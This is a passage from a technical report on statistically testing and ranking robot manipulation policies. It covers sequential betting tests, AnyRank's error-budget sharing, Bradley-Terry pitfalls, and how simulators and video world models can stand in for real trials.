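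With yes-or-no results on the apple task, none of the sequential tests could separate the two policies in 50 trials each, but N-SCORE needed 29 with progress scores. Progress scores helped because the fine-tuned model always completed part of the task, while the single-task policy sometimes completed none of it. This result shows a difference in average progress, but it doesn't establish which policy finishes the task more often.

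An older betting method called WSR did slightly better than N-SCORE on the real Toyota tasks, needing 260 trials, so most of the reduction in trials there came from stopping early and using progress scores, which both methods do. N-SCORE's way of choosing stakes mattered more on data from RoboArena, the network of university laboratories. N-SCORE ranked four policies there with 1,419 trials, while WSR used 1,881 and left one pair undecided. STEP, with yes-or-no results, used 1,979 and also left a pair undecided. In all, the replays drew on more than 4,500 real trials and 2,000 simulated ones.

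### Passing on an unused error budget

Ranking seven policies means comparing 21 pairs. If all seven were equally good and each comparison had an independent 5% chance of a false result, the chance of at least one false result would be 66%. A ranking's family-wise error rate is the chance that it puts at least one pair in the wrong order.

The Bonferroni correction, the simplest way to limit the overall chance of error, divides the permitted error equally among the pairs. With a total of 10%, each of the 21 pairs gets about 0.5%, and the tester must win 210 dollars on each instead of 10. AnyRank, the method that Badithela and colleagues built on N-SCORE, lowers this requirement by passing the permitted error of each decided comparison on to the undecided ones.

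The strength of the evidence in each comparison can be written as a p-value. In the betting test, it is 1 divided by the largest amount of money reached so far, so 100 dollars corresponds to 0.01. Suppose three comparisons have p-values of 0.01, 0.025 and 0.05, and the total error budget is 0.06. An equal split gives each comparison 0.02, which is enough to decide only the first. If the budget passes on, all three are decided:

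| Step | Undecided comparisons | Budget for each | Smallest p-value left | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.02 | 0.01 | decided, releases 0.02 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.03 | 0.025 | decided, releases 0.03 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.06 | 0.05 | decided |

The total chance of error stays within 0.06 even though the procedure reuses the budget from decided comparisons. Suppose the null hypothesis is true in $m$ of the comparisons, so any decision in them would be an error. Until the first error, the procedure has only decided comparisons where the null hypothesis is false, so at least $m$ are still undecided and each has a budget of at most $0.06/m$. The chance that any of the $m$ produces the first error is therefore at most $m\times0.06/m=0.06$.

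This equal sharing is called Holm's procedure. At the other extreme, the tester can put the comparisons in a fixed order, give the whole 0.06 to the first, and pass all of it to the next after each decision. Every comparison then needs only 17 dollars. But if the first comparison is between two nearly identical policies, it may never be decided, and then the tester can't pass the 0.06 on to the others.

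### Using a simulator's guess safely

AnyRank can use a compromise between equal sharing and a fixed order, based on a rough forecast of the results. The forecast might come from a few earlier real trials, a simulator, or a world model, which is a learned model that generates video of what a robot's actions would probably produce. If $d_i$ is the predicted gap between the two policies in comparison $i$, its starting budget is

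$$\alpha_i=\alpha\,\frac{e^{\gamma d_i}}{\sum_j e^{\gamma d_j}}.$$

The setting $\gamma$ controls how strongly the forecast affects the budgets. At $\gamma=0$ all the budgets are equal, and as $\gamma$ grows the rule approaches a fixed order. With predicted gaps of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, $\gamma=10$ and a total budget of 0.06, the starting budgets are about 0.051, 0.007 and 0.003. When a comparison ends, its budget is shared among the rest using similar weights.

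Most of the budget initially goes to the comparison that should be easiest, because it should end quickly and free its budget for the harder ones.

The guarantee holds even if the forecast is wrong, because the starting budgets always add up to $\alpha$. At worst, the tester gives a large budget to a comparison that takes a long time, and the others have to wait for it. However, the tester must fix the weights before collecting the trials that will decide the ranking. Changing them after seeing which policies were ahead could favour comparisons in which one policy was ahead by luck.

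Because the p-values stay valid at every moment, the tester can also use the latest results to choose which policy to run next. A comparison can use only as many pairs of trials as its less-tested policy has completed. For each policy, AnyRank considers the undecided comparisons in which that policy has no more trials than the other, and sets its score to the largest budget among them. It then picks policy $j$ with probability proportional to $e^{\text{score}_j}$. With a total budget of 0.1, these weights range only from 1 to about 1.11, so the formula as published only mildly favors policies with higher scores.

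The ranking can also include some comparisons inferred from others. If policy A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Badithela and colleagues prove that adding this conclusion doesn't raise the chance of error.

### Trials saved by AnyRank

Badithela and colleagues tested AnyRank on more than 7,000 trials of over 20 policies, limiting the total chance of error to 10%. On four RoboArena policies with fairly large gaps between them, AnyRank reached a complete ranking with about half as many trials as the Bonferroni method. AnyRank used a forecast based on 20 earlier real trials of each policy.

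AnyRank sometimes saved fewer trials. In artificial data for ten policies, it needed 3,259 trials to decide all 45 pairs, 37% fewer than the 5,191 Bonferroni needed. With five policies, it needed 8% fewer. With 20 policies and a limit of 500 trials each, AnyRank and Bonferroni used almost the same number of trials (9,075 and 9,220), but AnyRank decided 182 of the 190 pairs and Bonferroni decided 175.

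Little of the reduction in trials came from forecasts. In a towel-folding experiment, a world model's forecast scores correlated closely with the real scores (0.89), and AnyRank needed 195 trials with the forecast and 204 without it. Using the forecast to set a fixed order took 188 trials. In a carrot task, the correlation was only 0.18, and the forecast slightly increased the number of trials.

Even a good forecast doesn't help much when two policies perform almost equally well. On one of the Toyota tasks, pushing a coaster to a mug, the simulated and real scores of three policies had a correlation above 0.99. But two of the policies performed so similarly that 50 real trials of each weren't enough to rank them. Across the Toyota data, AnyRank decided more comparisons than Bonferroni and used fewer trials, but it did about as well without a forecast as with one.

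When the evidence is too weak, AnyRank leaves some pairs of policies undecided. With all the available data on seven RoboArena policies, it ranked π0-FAST, PG-Diff, π0 and PG-Bin in that order. It could not rank the other three against each other, or against π0-FAST or PG-Diff. The fixed-order version also could not rank those three against π0, which left three more pairs undecided.

### Errors in Bradley-Terry rankings

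The Bradley-Terry model, which turns wins and losses into one rating per policy, nearly always gives a complete ranking, even when the evidence is weak. Badithela and colleagues tested several ranking methods with 1,200 trials of the four RoboArena policies. The standard Bradley-Terry model and the leaderboard's version, which allows ties, both ranked PG-Diff above π0-FAST. AnyRank left that pair undecided at 1,200 trials, then ranked π0-FAST higher with more data.

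Every version of the model changed its ranking of seven policies as the data grew from 2,450 trials to 5,106. The version that combines hidden groups of tasks with progress scores put PG-Diff above π0 when ranking four policies but below it when ranking seven, although the data for those two policies had not changed. In a ranking of 15 policies, the leaderboard's version put one policy in fourth place after only eight comparisons.

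Nobody knows the true order of the real policies, so error rates have to be measured on artificial policies with known success rates. One test used five policies with success rates of 20%, 40%, 40%, 60% and 80%, and counted ranking either 40% policy above the other as a mistake. AnyRank made a mistake in 4.5% of 200 repetitions, within its 5% limit. The standard Bradley-Terry model almost never reports a tie, so by this definition it was wrong nearly every time. If one of the two equal policies had been very slightly better, the Bradley-Terry model would still have been wrong about half the time.

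The Bradley-Terry model can rank policies in the wrong order even with unlimited data. For example, an erratic policy might get a full score 70% of the time and zero otherwise, while a steady one always scores 0.8 or 0.9. The steady policy has the higher average, 0.85 against 0.70, but the erratic one wins 70% of their comparisons. If a third policy gets a full score 30% of the time and zero otherwise, the model will rank the erratic policy first. When Badithela and colleagues ran the hidden-groups version of the model on 1,000 comparisons, with an added correction meant to limit errors to 5%, it gave the wrong order in five of six runs and no clear order in the sixth.

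This is an error only if the ranking is meant to show average performance. The erratic policy does win most comparisons, and a person who cares about the best result of a single attempt might prefer it. For ranking by average performance, sorting the policies by their average scores was about as accurate as the Bradley-Terry model in the artificial tests, although sorting doesn't limit the chance of error either.

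### What the error limit assumes

All these guarantees assume that each trial is drawn independently from the same range of tasks and scenes, and that nothing else changes during testing. The order of the trials can greatly affect the result. Suppose A succeeds 80% of the time with drawers and B 50%, and the figures are reversed with cups, so their averages are equal. If a tester runs all the drawer trials first to avoid changing the scene, a well-chosen stake will reach 20 dollars after about 31 pairs, and the tester will stop and declare A better without testing either policy on cups.

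Shuffling the tasks prevents this and satisfies the statistical assumption, but it adds scene changes, which goes against the advice to limit switching between tasks. A tester can still work through one task at a time by treating each as a separate comparison, or by waiting until every task is finished before drawing a conclusion.

Badithela and colleagues checked the records of all 34 policies in their study for gradual changes, such as a camera slipping or a gripper wearing out. They found no significant drift at the 10% level. If each test had exactly a 10% chance of a false alarm, about three of the 34 should have given one, so the true chance was probably lower and the tests could have missed small changes.

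In both RoboArena and the Toyota study, testers ran several policies from the same starting arrangement, so the results within a group are not independent of each other. *Beyond Binary Success* warns that this could make a test overconfident if one policy tends to succeed from arrangements where the other fails. The problem applies to STEP, which calculates probabilities as if the two results in a pair were independent. The basic betting argument does not need that assumption, because the expected value of each bet depends only on the difference between the two policies' averages. It still needs each pair of trials to be independent of the next.

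AnyRank's limit on the chance of error also assumes that no two policies have exactly the same average. If two are tied, the chance of declaring either one better could be twice the limit. Badithela and colleagues consider exact ties very unlikely across varied tasks, but a more cautious tester can halve the limit to allow for them.

Finally, these tests compare particular saved policies. If a laboratory trained the same model again on the same data, the resulting policy might be better or worse. The Toyota team notes that its intervals don't include this variation, which would be very expensive to measure. The tests therefore give weaker evidence about which training method is better than about which saved policy is better.

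### A better average can hide a worse task

In the Toyota study, the fine-tuned model beat the single-task policies on average, both in simulation and on real robots. But of the 16 simulated tasks from its original training, it was significantly better on only three under normal conditions, significantly worse on one and indistinguishable on the other 12, even with about 200 trials of each policy per task. When the team changed the lighting, textures and camera positions, it was significantly better on ten and worse on one.

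Under normal conditions, the task it did worse on was turning a cup upside down. It succeeded in only 33.5% of 200 trials, and in 89 of them the robot never left its starting position. Under the altered conditions, the robot no longer froze, and the weak task was stacking plates from a rack. The team found no systematic cause for the weak performance on that task.

The plate result might be due to chance. The team limited the chance of a false difference to 5% within each task but not across all 16, so up to 0.8 tasks on average could show one. But chance can't plausibly explain a robot failing to move in 89 trials.

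A tester who needs the new policy to be better at every task can test for that directly. Snyder and colleagues did so with two sizes of Octo on three simulated tasks, using a 1% error limit for each. The smaller model succeeded more often on all three:

| Task | Larger model | Smaller model | Trials of each before STEP decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a spoon on a towel | 8.4% | 38.6% | 36 |
| Put an eggplant in a basket | 40.0% | 56.4% | 131 |
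| Stack a cube | 0% | 3.0% | 225 |

The comparison took 392 trials of each model in total, 32% fewer than an older sequential test needed. Snyder and colleagues added the 1% error limits for the three tasks and reported an overall limit of 3%, but the true limit is 1%. The test can wrongly show that the smaller model is better at every task only if it gives a false result on a task where that model isn't better, and the chance of that on any one such task is at most 1%.

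## Testing policies in simulated scenes and generated video

A computer can test a policy overnight without anyone resetting the scene. AnyRank can safely use the results of these tests as a forecast, because real trials still determine the ranking. Replacing real trials with these results requires evidence that they match what the robot would do.

The two main replacements for the physical scene are simulators and world models. A simulator stores each object's shape, mass and friction, computes how things move when the arm touches them, and renders the camera images. A world model, a neural network trained on video, generates the images directly, without an explicit list of objects or physical laws. In both cases, the policy is the same program that would run on the real robot.

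### Matching a simulator to a real robot

In *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024) introduced SIMPLER, a set of simulated scenes that copy two common robot set-ups. They wanted whichever of two policies did better on the real robot to also score higher in simulation, so that developers could use the simulator between real tests. They did not aim to reproduce each policy's exact success rate.

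A policy trained on real data can fail in a simulator because the simulated arm responds differently to the same commands. To correct this, Li and colleagues took recorded movements from existing datasets, replayed the commands in the simulator and measured how far the simulated gripper strayed from the recorded path. If the real gripper was at position $\mathbf x_i$ at step $i$ and the simulated one at $\mathbf x'_i$, the average error over $T$ steps is

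$$\frac1T\sum_{i=1}^{T}\lVert \mathbf x_i-\mathbf x'_i\rVert .$$

They added a similar term for the gripper's orientation, then searched for the joint stiffness and damping that minimized the total. With the real controller's settings, the simulated arm missed a Coke can that the same commands had picked up in reality. With the settings from the search, it picked up the can.

The simulated images also have to look like the real ones. Li and colleagues erased the robot and the movable objects from a real photograph and used the result as a backdrop for the simulated arm and objects. They then copied real textures onto the objects and recoloured the arm. On the drawer tasks, these steps cut the average gap between real and simulated success rates from 27 percentage points to 14. Matching the backdrop and the drawer but not the arm left the gap at 25 points, and the ranking of the three policies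 was further from the real one than with no matching. Li and colleagues suspect that an inconsistent picture can confuse a policy more than a uniformly artificial one.

One policy, Octo-Base, never picked up the can with the original simulated arm, but did so 29% of the time with one recoloured version. To test whether the arm's appearance also mattered in reality, Li and colleagues wrapped the real arm in gift paper. Octo-Base was more sensitive to the change than another policy, RT-1-X, as in simulation. The simulator also reproduced the effect of new table surfaces. Patterned surfaces lowered success by 25 points in reality and 24 in simulation, while plain colours lowered it by 4 points in reality and 2 in simulation.

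### Two measures of agreement

Studies of simulators usually report two numbers. The Pearson correlation, $r$, measures how close the results lie to a straight line. If policy $i$ has a real success rate $x_i$ and a predicted rate $y_i$, with averages $\bar x$ and $\bar y$, then

$$r=\frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)(y_i-\bar y)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (y_i-\bar y)^2}}.$$

The Pearson correlation is 1 if the points lie exactly on a rising line, 0 if there is no linear relationship, and −1 if they lie exactly on a falling line.

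The other measure concerns the order of the policies. A rank violation is a pair that the predictor puts in the opposite order to their real results. Li and colleagues wanted a measure that would treat swapping two nearly equal policies as a smaller mistake than swapping a good one and a bad one. Their mean maximum rank violation, or MMRV, finds the violation with the largest real gap for each of the $N$ policies, and averages these gaps:

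$$\text{MMRV}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_{j}\;|x_i-x_j|\cdot\mathbf 1\big[(y_i<y_j)\neq(x_i<x_j)\big].$$

The term $\mathbf 1[\cdot]$ is 1 when the two orders disagree and 0 otherwise. An MMRV of zero means that there were no violations.

Here are three imaginary predictors for the same four policies, with success rates in per cent:

| Policy | Real | Predictor 1 | Predictor 2 | Predictor 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
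| A | 80 | 40 | 80 | 50 |
| B | 60 | 30 | 56 | 60 |
| C | 56 | 28 | 60 | 56 |
| D | 20 | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| Pearson $r$ | | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| MMRV | | 0 | 0.02 | 0.17 |
| Average error (points) | | 27 | 2 | 7.5 |

Predictor 1 gives exactly half of each real rate. Halving every $y_i$ halves both the numerator and the denominator of the formula for $r$, so the correlation stays at 1. The policies are also in the right order, so the MMRV is zero. A developer choosing between the policies could rely on this predictor, but a buyer would see a predicted success rate of 40% for a robot that succeeds 80% of the time. Predictor 3 is much closer to the real rates on average but ranks the wrong policy first.

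For six policies on three kinds of task, SIMPLER had an average correlation of 0.92 and an average MMRV of 0.056. Three of the six were the same policy saved at the beginning of training, at 15% and at the end. Li and colleagues warn that $r$ depends on the range of the policies' performance. Including a barely trained policy makes a high correlation easier to get. Choosing between two good checkpoints is harder because the difference between them is smaller.

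### Building a scene from a phone video

SIMPLER's scenes took manual work, especially the cabinet with drawers. Ranawaka, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *SimFoundry*, automated most of it:

1. Someone films the table with a phone. The software takes a frame from the video and estimates how far away each point is.
2. A vision-language model lists the objects. Other models cut one object out of the picture and fill in the gap behind it, then repeat this until no objects are left.
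3. A further model turns each cut-out into a three-dimensional shape, and the software positions it to match the estimated distances. For a drawer or a lid, a vision-language model proposes where the rail or hinge should be and revises the proposal after seeing the part move.
4. A vision-language model estimates each object's mass and friction, and a physics simulator lets the objects settle on the table.

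This takes about five minutes per object. For the experiments with robots, a person also spent a few minutes adjusting the scene.

Ranawaka and colleagues then compared simulated and real success rates on seven tasks. Five policies attempted the four easier tasks without any extra training. Three policies attempted the harder ones, after fine-tuning on 50 real demonstrations of each. Each policy had 25 trials per task, with the objects placed in the same range of positions in both settings but not always in exactly the same spots. The average correlation was 0.911 and the average MMRV was 0.018. These are the results for four of the tasks, with the real success rate before the slash and the simulated one after it, in per cent:

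| Policy | Marker in cup | Clear table | Store marker in drawer | Throw away trash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 40 / 40 | 0 / 12 | 48 / 4 | 20 / 0 |
| π0.5 | 92 / 88 | 40 / 36 | 60 / 20 | 48 / 4 |
| GR00T N1.6 | 28 / 28 | 0 / 0 | 32 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 88 / 88 | 8 / 28 | – | – |
| DreamZero | 88 / 80 | 16 / 28 | – | – |
| Pearson $r$ | 0.995 | 0.810 | 0.915 | 0.910 |

The average correlation was similar for the two groups of tasks, at 0.92 for the four easier ones and 0.90 for the three harder ones, but the simulated rates were much less accurate on the harder tasks. They were off by about 9 percentage points on average on the easier tasks. On the harder ones, they were 36 points too low on average and never too high.

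In the trash task, π0.5's simulated rate of 4% is one success in 25 trials, and the other two policies had none. The correlation of 0.91 therefore depends on a single simulated trial. If that trial had failed, all three simulated rates would have been zero and the correlation undefined. If the one success had been π0's instead, $r$ would have been −0.10.

The marker-in-cup task has the highest correlation mainly because the simulator easily separates its two weak policies from its three strong ones. Among the three strong policies, $r$ is 0.50. Their real success rates differ by only one success in 25 trials, which is too little to rank them even by the real results.

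Ranawaka and colleagues raised the average correlation on the harder tasks from 0.90 to 0.95 by starting the simulated trials partway through, for example with the drawer already open. This also brought the simulated success rates for storing the marker (52%, 76% and 36%) close to the real ones (48%, 60% and 32%). But in the real trials the policies still had to open the drawer, so this compares an easier simulated task with the full real one. Starting partway through helps to show where policies fail and may be useful for ranking them, but the closer rates don't mean that the simulation is more accurate.

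Ranawaka and colleagues also compared SimFoundry with an earlier system, PolaRiS, whose average correlation on their tasks was about 0.6 lower. PolaRiS's developers recommend briefly training each policy on simulated images before testing it. The comparison left out this step to test existing policies unchanged, so it doesn't show how well PolaRiS works when used as recommended.

### Policies that have trained in the simulator

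The policies in the table had trained on real demonstrations. Ranawaka and colleagues also used their scenes to produce training data, and the results show what happens when a simulator tests policies that it helped to train. These are the success rates of three versions of π0.5, in per cent:

| Training data | Store marker, simulated | Store marker, real | Throw away trash, simulated | Throw away trash, real |
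|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated only | 60 | 20 | 48 | 20 |
| Real only | 20 | 60 | 4 | 48 |
| Both | 60 | 92 | 60 | 96 |

On both tasks, the version with simulated training performs better than the version with real training in the simulator, but worse in reality. Across the same three versions of π0 and π0.5 combined, the correlation for the marker task is only 0.31, compared with 0.915 for the three policies trained on real data.

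The largest gap between simulated and real results was for a two-armed robot's policy trained only on simulated trash-throwing, which succeeded in 97% of simulated trials and no real ones. But a policy trained the same way to put a pot on a stove succeeded in 85% of simulated trials and 91% of real ones. When a policy learns to depend on the simulator's images and physics, its simulated score is a poor predictor of how it will perform on the real robot. Simulated comparisons are most reliable when all the policies have had the same exposure to the simulator.

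Benchmarks that supply simulated training data have to deal with this. *X2Real* (2026), from the Chinese company X Square Robot, describes a benchmark of 44 simulated tasks that keeps the training scenes separate from the test scenes and varies the test scenes. The company reports a correlation of 0.84 between simulated and real scores for a model trained only on real data. This correlation seems to refer to a single model, so it may show that simulated scores separate hard tasks from easy ones rather than good policies from bad ones. A news report on the launch, *自变量发布 X2Real 仿真评测基准* (高, 2026), gives higher figures of 0.96 for success rates and 0.99 for progress scores, without explaining the difference.

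Most laboratories do not yet rely on simulators, despite high correlations between simulated and real results. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) note in *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* that simulated benchmarks have become more realistic and diverse, but few researchers use them as a substitute for real tests.

### Generating the next frames

With a world model, nobody has to build the scene, because the test starts from a photograph:

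1. The robot's cameras record the starting arrangement. The policy receives these images and the instruction, and outputs the next stretch of movement, such as one second.
2. The world model receives the recent frames and the planned movement, and generates the frames that the cameras would probably record.
3. The policy receives the newest generated frames in place of real ones and outputs the next movement.
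4. This repeats until the time limit, and then a person or a vision-language model watches the video and decides whether the robot succeeded.

Many current world models generate frames by removing noise. During training, the software compresses a real clip into a list of numbers $\mathbf x_0$ and mixes it with random noise $\boldsymbol\epsilon$:

$$\mathbf x_t=(1-t)\,\mathbf x_0+t\,\boldsymbol\epsilon .$$

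Here $t$ is the share of noise in the mixture. The network receives the mixture, the earlier frames and the robot's actions, and learns to predict $\boldsymbol\epsilon-\mathbf x_0$, the direction from the clean clip to the noise. To generate a new clip, it starts from pure noise at $t=1$ and moves in the opposite direction in small steps until $t=0$. Different starting noise produces a different video, so the same actions can lead to a success in one video and a failure in another.

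Errors build up because each new stretch of video starts from generated frames. If the world model draws the cup a centimetre too far left, the policy reaches for it there, and the next frames continue from a situation that would not have happened in reality. Suppose each second of video has an independent 5% chance of an error that changes the outcome. About a third of eight-second videos would then contain such an error, as would about 95% of one-minute videos.

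A simulator can also drift from reality over a long task, but it tracks where every object is. A world model can lose an object that passes behind the arm, or create a new one.

### Eight Gemini policies in a video model

Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, fine-tuned Google DeepMind's video model Veo 2 on robot recordings. Their robot has two arms and four cameras. They put the four views side by side in one picture so the model generates them together and keeps them consistent.

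Researchers tested eight versions of a Gemini Robotics policy on five tasks, such as putting grapes in one compartment of a box. The tests used 80 combinations of scene and instruction. Some instructions were misspelled, reworded or written in another language. Each generated trial started from the same camera images as a real one and lasted eight seconds. People scored the videos as successes or failures.

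Choromanski and colleagues report that the video model ranked the eight policies accurately, with a strong linear correlation between predicted and real success rates. The predicted rates were lower than the real ones, so they were better for comparing policies than for estimating any one policy's success rate. The study includes more than 1,600 real trials, some of which checked predictions for altered scenes that the researchers had created by editing photographs.

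This is good evidence for one common use, choosing between versions of a policy within one laboratory. 1X, a robotics company, uses its own world model to pick the best checkpoint from a training run. However, conditions in the main Veo test were favourable because the tasks and objects resembled those in the training data of both the policies and the video model. Eight seconds is also too short for many household jobs. Choromanski and colleagues say that generating consistent video of a minute or more from several cameras is still a goal.

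They also found errors when the robot touched objects, especially small ones. In one video, a new object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling another. They expect more varied recordings of contact to reduce such errors, but they didn't test this.

Contact is a problem for simulators too, for a different reason. A simulator applies its laws of motion consistently, but it needs a shape, mass and friction value for each object, and both SIMPLER and SimFoundry rely partly on estimates. Small errors in those estimates can determine whether a marker slips out of the gripper. Li and colleagues chose mostly rigid objects because simulators handle them reasonably well. Cloth and liquids are harder to simulate, but a video model can at least generate them without anyone specifying their physics.

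### Replaying 90 recorded sessions

Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) introduced a world model called HF-WM in *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* and compared its predictions with results from RoboArena, the network of university laboratories. They chose six policies and 90 sessions in which all six had attempted the same task, for a total of 540 trials. HF-WM generated a video of each trial, and OpenAI's GPT-5 judged whether the robot had succeeded.

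The correlation between predicted and real success rates was 0.983. The predicted rates differed from the real ones by an average of 2.4 percentage points, so they were close in value as well as in order. The MMRV of 0.002 came from one pair of policies with equal predicted rates. One of them succeeded in one more real session than the other, a gap of 1/90, and dividing that gap by the six policies gives 0.002.

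These are some of the strongest results for any world model, but the policies did not respond to the generated video. HF-WM received the first image of each trial and the policy's whole sequence of actions, which evidently came from the recording of the real trial, so errors in the video could not affect the actions. If generated video replaced real testing, the policy would have to respond to the generated frames, and errors could build up as described above.

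A world model that follows the arm's movements accurately can also get clues about the outcome from the recorded actions. A policy that misses a cup often goes back and tries again, while one that has grasped it moves on to the bowl. Each prediction also used the actions from a real trial, so the experiment didn't save any trials. Testing the same six policies with HF-WM generating the video as they act would show whether the predictions stay accurate without recorded actions.

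In another experiment, Tu and colleagues used HF-WM to help a live policy choose its movements. In a simulated benchmark of 90 tasks, the policy proposed four next movements at each step, HF-WM generated a short video of each, and another model chose the most promising one. The policy's success rate rose from 27.8% to 30.0%. The short predictions were accurate enough to help a little, but this doesn't show that HF-WM can predict a policy's success rate over a whole task.

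A predicted success rate can also match the real one when predictions for individual trials are wrong. Suppose a policy is tested in 90 trials, and a world model and its judge predict success in ten that really failed and failure in ten that really succeeded. If the other predictions are correct, the predicted rate will be exactly right, but someone using the videos to find out why the policy fails would miss ten real failures and study ten trials that really succeeded.

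### How much six policies can prove

The 540 trials make each success rate more precise, but the correlation has only six points, one for each policy. A standard method for finding an approximate confidence interval, Fisher's transformation, converts $r$ to

$$z=\frac12\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}$$

and takes the range $z\pm1.96/\sqrt{n-3}$, where $n$ is the number of policies. For $r=0.983$ and $n=6$, $z$ is 2.38 and the range is 1.25 to 3.51. Converting back gives a 95% interval for the correlation of 0.85 to 0.998.

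This interval is calculated as if the six policies were a random sample from a larger population whose success rates roughly follow a bell curve. Researchers usually test whichever policies they can get, so the true uncertainty about a seventh policy, especially one of a new kind, may be larger.

With three policies, as in SimFoundry's harder tasks, $n-3$ is zero and the method gives no interval. Three points often lie near a line by chance. If the real and simulated rates were unrelated and followed bell curves, three policies would still show a correlation of 0.91 or higher about one time in seven.

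The average error of 2.4 points measures how closely HF-WM reproduced the results of these 90 sessions. However well the videos matched, if a policy succeeded in 45 of the 90 sessions, the 95% Wilson interval for its long-run success rate would be 40% to 60%.

Accuracy also varies between tasks. In the AnyRank experiments, a world model's scores matched real scores well for folding a towel but poorly for a task with a carrot. A high correlation on one set of tasks therefore isn't a good reason to skip real trials on another.

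### Generated successes that would fail in reality

Most robot recordings used for training show a person completing a task. A world model trained on them has many examples of a gripper closing on a cup and lifting it, but few of a gripper closing just beside the cup. When a weak policy misses the cup this way, the model may still generate video of the gripper lifting it.

In one example from *MiraBench* (2026), a set of tests for world models, the text given to a video model described a humanoid robot failing to lift a milk carton, but the generated video showed the robot grasping the carton and lifting it smoothly. Nothing in the video looked wrong, so a viewer who didn't know the real outcome would have had no reason to doubt it.

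*DreamTrue* (2026) measured the effect with 240 recorded action sequences from four policies, using a physics simulator as the reference instead of a real robot. For the original world model, the best-fitting line between the true success rate $x$ and the predicted rate $y$ was

$$y=0.919x+0.087 .$$

The predicted success rate would be about 9% for a policy that always fails and about 100% for one that always succeeds. The error is largest for the weakest policies because they have the most failures for the model to turn into successes.

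This kind of optimism doesn't necessarily lower the correlation. Suppose a world model preserves every success and turns a fifth of failures into successes. A true success rate of $x$ then becomes $0.2+0.8x$, so true rates of 10%, 50% and 90% become 28%, 60% and 92%. These points lie on a straight line, so their correlation $r$ is exactly 1.

The ranking can be wrong if the world model turns some kinds of failure into success more often than others. For example, policy A might succeed half the time and otherwise narrowly miss the object, while policy B succeeds 55% of the time and otherwise reaches for the wrong object. If the world model turns 40% of the near misses into grasps but only 5% of the wrong choices into right ones, the predicted success rates are 70% for A and 57% for B, which reverses their order.

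Developers have tried to correct the bias by training their models on what happens when actions go wrong. In *DreamTrue*, further training on altered actions reduced the average error in the success rate from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points and nearly removed the overall bias. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) compared generated trials with real ones and found that rival models often overestimated success. Its own model had a smaller bias, but its developers say the model still needs work on failures involving contact.

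Tu and colleagues took successful recordings and changed the commands, for example by reopening the gripper too early or shifting the arm. They had no videos of what the altered commands would lead to. HF-WM generated four videos for each altered sequence, and training favoured those with the highest combined score for how closely the robot followed the commands and whether the scene was physically plausible. When they rewarded plausibility alone, the model tended to produce scenes in which almost nothing moved.

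To check the result, the researchers used another network to estimate the robot's actions from a generated video and compared the estimates with the true commands. The best rival had an error of 0.45 on successful trials and 0.71 on failed ones, compared with 0.33 and 0.34 for HF-WM. HF-WM's error on failed trials was already 0.38 before the training on altered actions, so most of its advantage came from earlier training, which included many videos of people handling objects. The successful trials came from DROID, a dataset used to train HF-WM, while the failed ones came from separate recordings, so unfamiliar scenes may partly explain why the rivals did worse on failed trials.

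Tu and colleagues also found that the world model followed the robot's actions less faithfully when it was given a text description of the task, because the video could follow the text instead. Given the instruction to put a cup in a bowl, for example, the model might generate a cup going into a bowl whatever the arm does. They therefore used the same general sentence for every robot trial.

Making a world model more pessimistic does not ensure that it can tell good actions from bad ones. *World Models Dream of Success* (2026) tested a model that assigns a value to each predicted outcome. Training it on new failures lowered its values for failing actions, but also for successful ones. In another test, the researchers labelled every altered action as a failure, including 580 that had succeeded. This also reduced the optimism, but on new examples the model separated good actions from bad ones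 much less well than the researchers' own method did. That method needs a reliable record of what each altered action actually leads to, and the researchers have not tested whether it improves the ranking of policies.

Several of these models predicted too many successes, while the Veo model predicted too few. A tester therefore needs some real trials to correct a new world model's predicted success rates.

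### Judging success automatically

In a simulator, a short program can decide whether the robot succeeded, because it can read every object's position. If the task is to put a marker in a cup, the program can check that the marker's centre is inside the cup and the gripper is open. This check always gives the same result for the same final state, but a badly written one may accept a marker balanced on the rim.

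A generated video has no such record of positions, so a person or a model has to watch it and score it. People scored the Veo videos, which took human time but no robot time. Choromanski and colleagues plan to use vision-language models instead, as Tu and colleagues did with GPT-5.

*No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of about 150 ways to judge robot behaviour, points out that judging a generated trial means deciding both whether the policy succeeded in the video and whether the video shows what would really have happened. The survey found that cheaper and faster judges are generally less trustworthy. For GigaWorld-1, people rated generated videos on a four-level scale that combined both decisions, and its developers then trained a vision-language model to reproduce the ratings on many more videos.

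A judge that checks only whether the task was completed can accept a physically impossible video. If a block disappears from the table and reappears in the bowl, the last frame shows a success. A stricter judge could reject the video, but evaluators must then either count the trial as a failure or discard it. Discarding such trials would favour policies whose failures are hard to generate realistically.

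The judge's errors and the world model's errors can also cancel out. Suppose the world model turns a fifth of failures into successes, and the judge misses one success in six. A policy with a true success rate of 50% would appear to succeed in 60% of the videos, and the judge's misses would lower this to 50%. For a policy with a true rate of 20%, the same errors would give an estimate of 30%. If the system were tested only on policies that succeed about half the time, it would look accurate but would overrate weaker policies.

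Testers can measure the two errors separately. They can run the judge on real videos with known results to see how often it is wrong, and have people score the generated videos to see how often the world model changes the outcome. *DreamTrue* used human scores, so its errors came mostly from the generated videos. The HF-WM figures combine both errors. The 540 real trials already have human labels, so having GPT-5 judge their videos would show how much of the error comes from the judge.

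## Correcting simulated results with a small number of real trials

A tester who knows that a simulator overstates a policy's success rate by 16 percentage points can subtract 16 points from the simulated result. Measuring that error requires paired trials, in which the same policy runs from the same starting arrangement in simulation and on the real robot.

Suppose a policy succeeds in 80% of 1,000 simulated trials. The tester then runs it in 50 other scenes, once each in simulation and in reality, and it succeeds in 39 of the simulated trials and 31 of the real ones. The simulated success rate in those scenes was 16 percentage points too high (78% instead of 62%), so the corrected estimate is 80% minus 16 points, or 64%.

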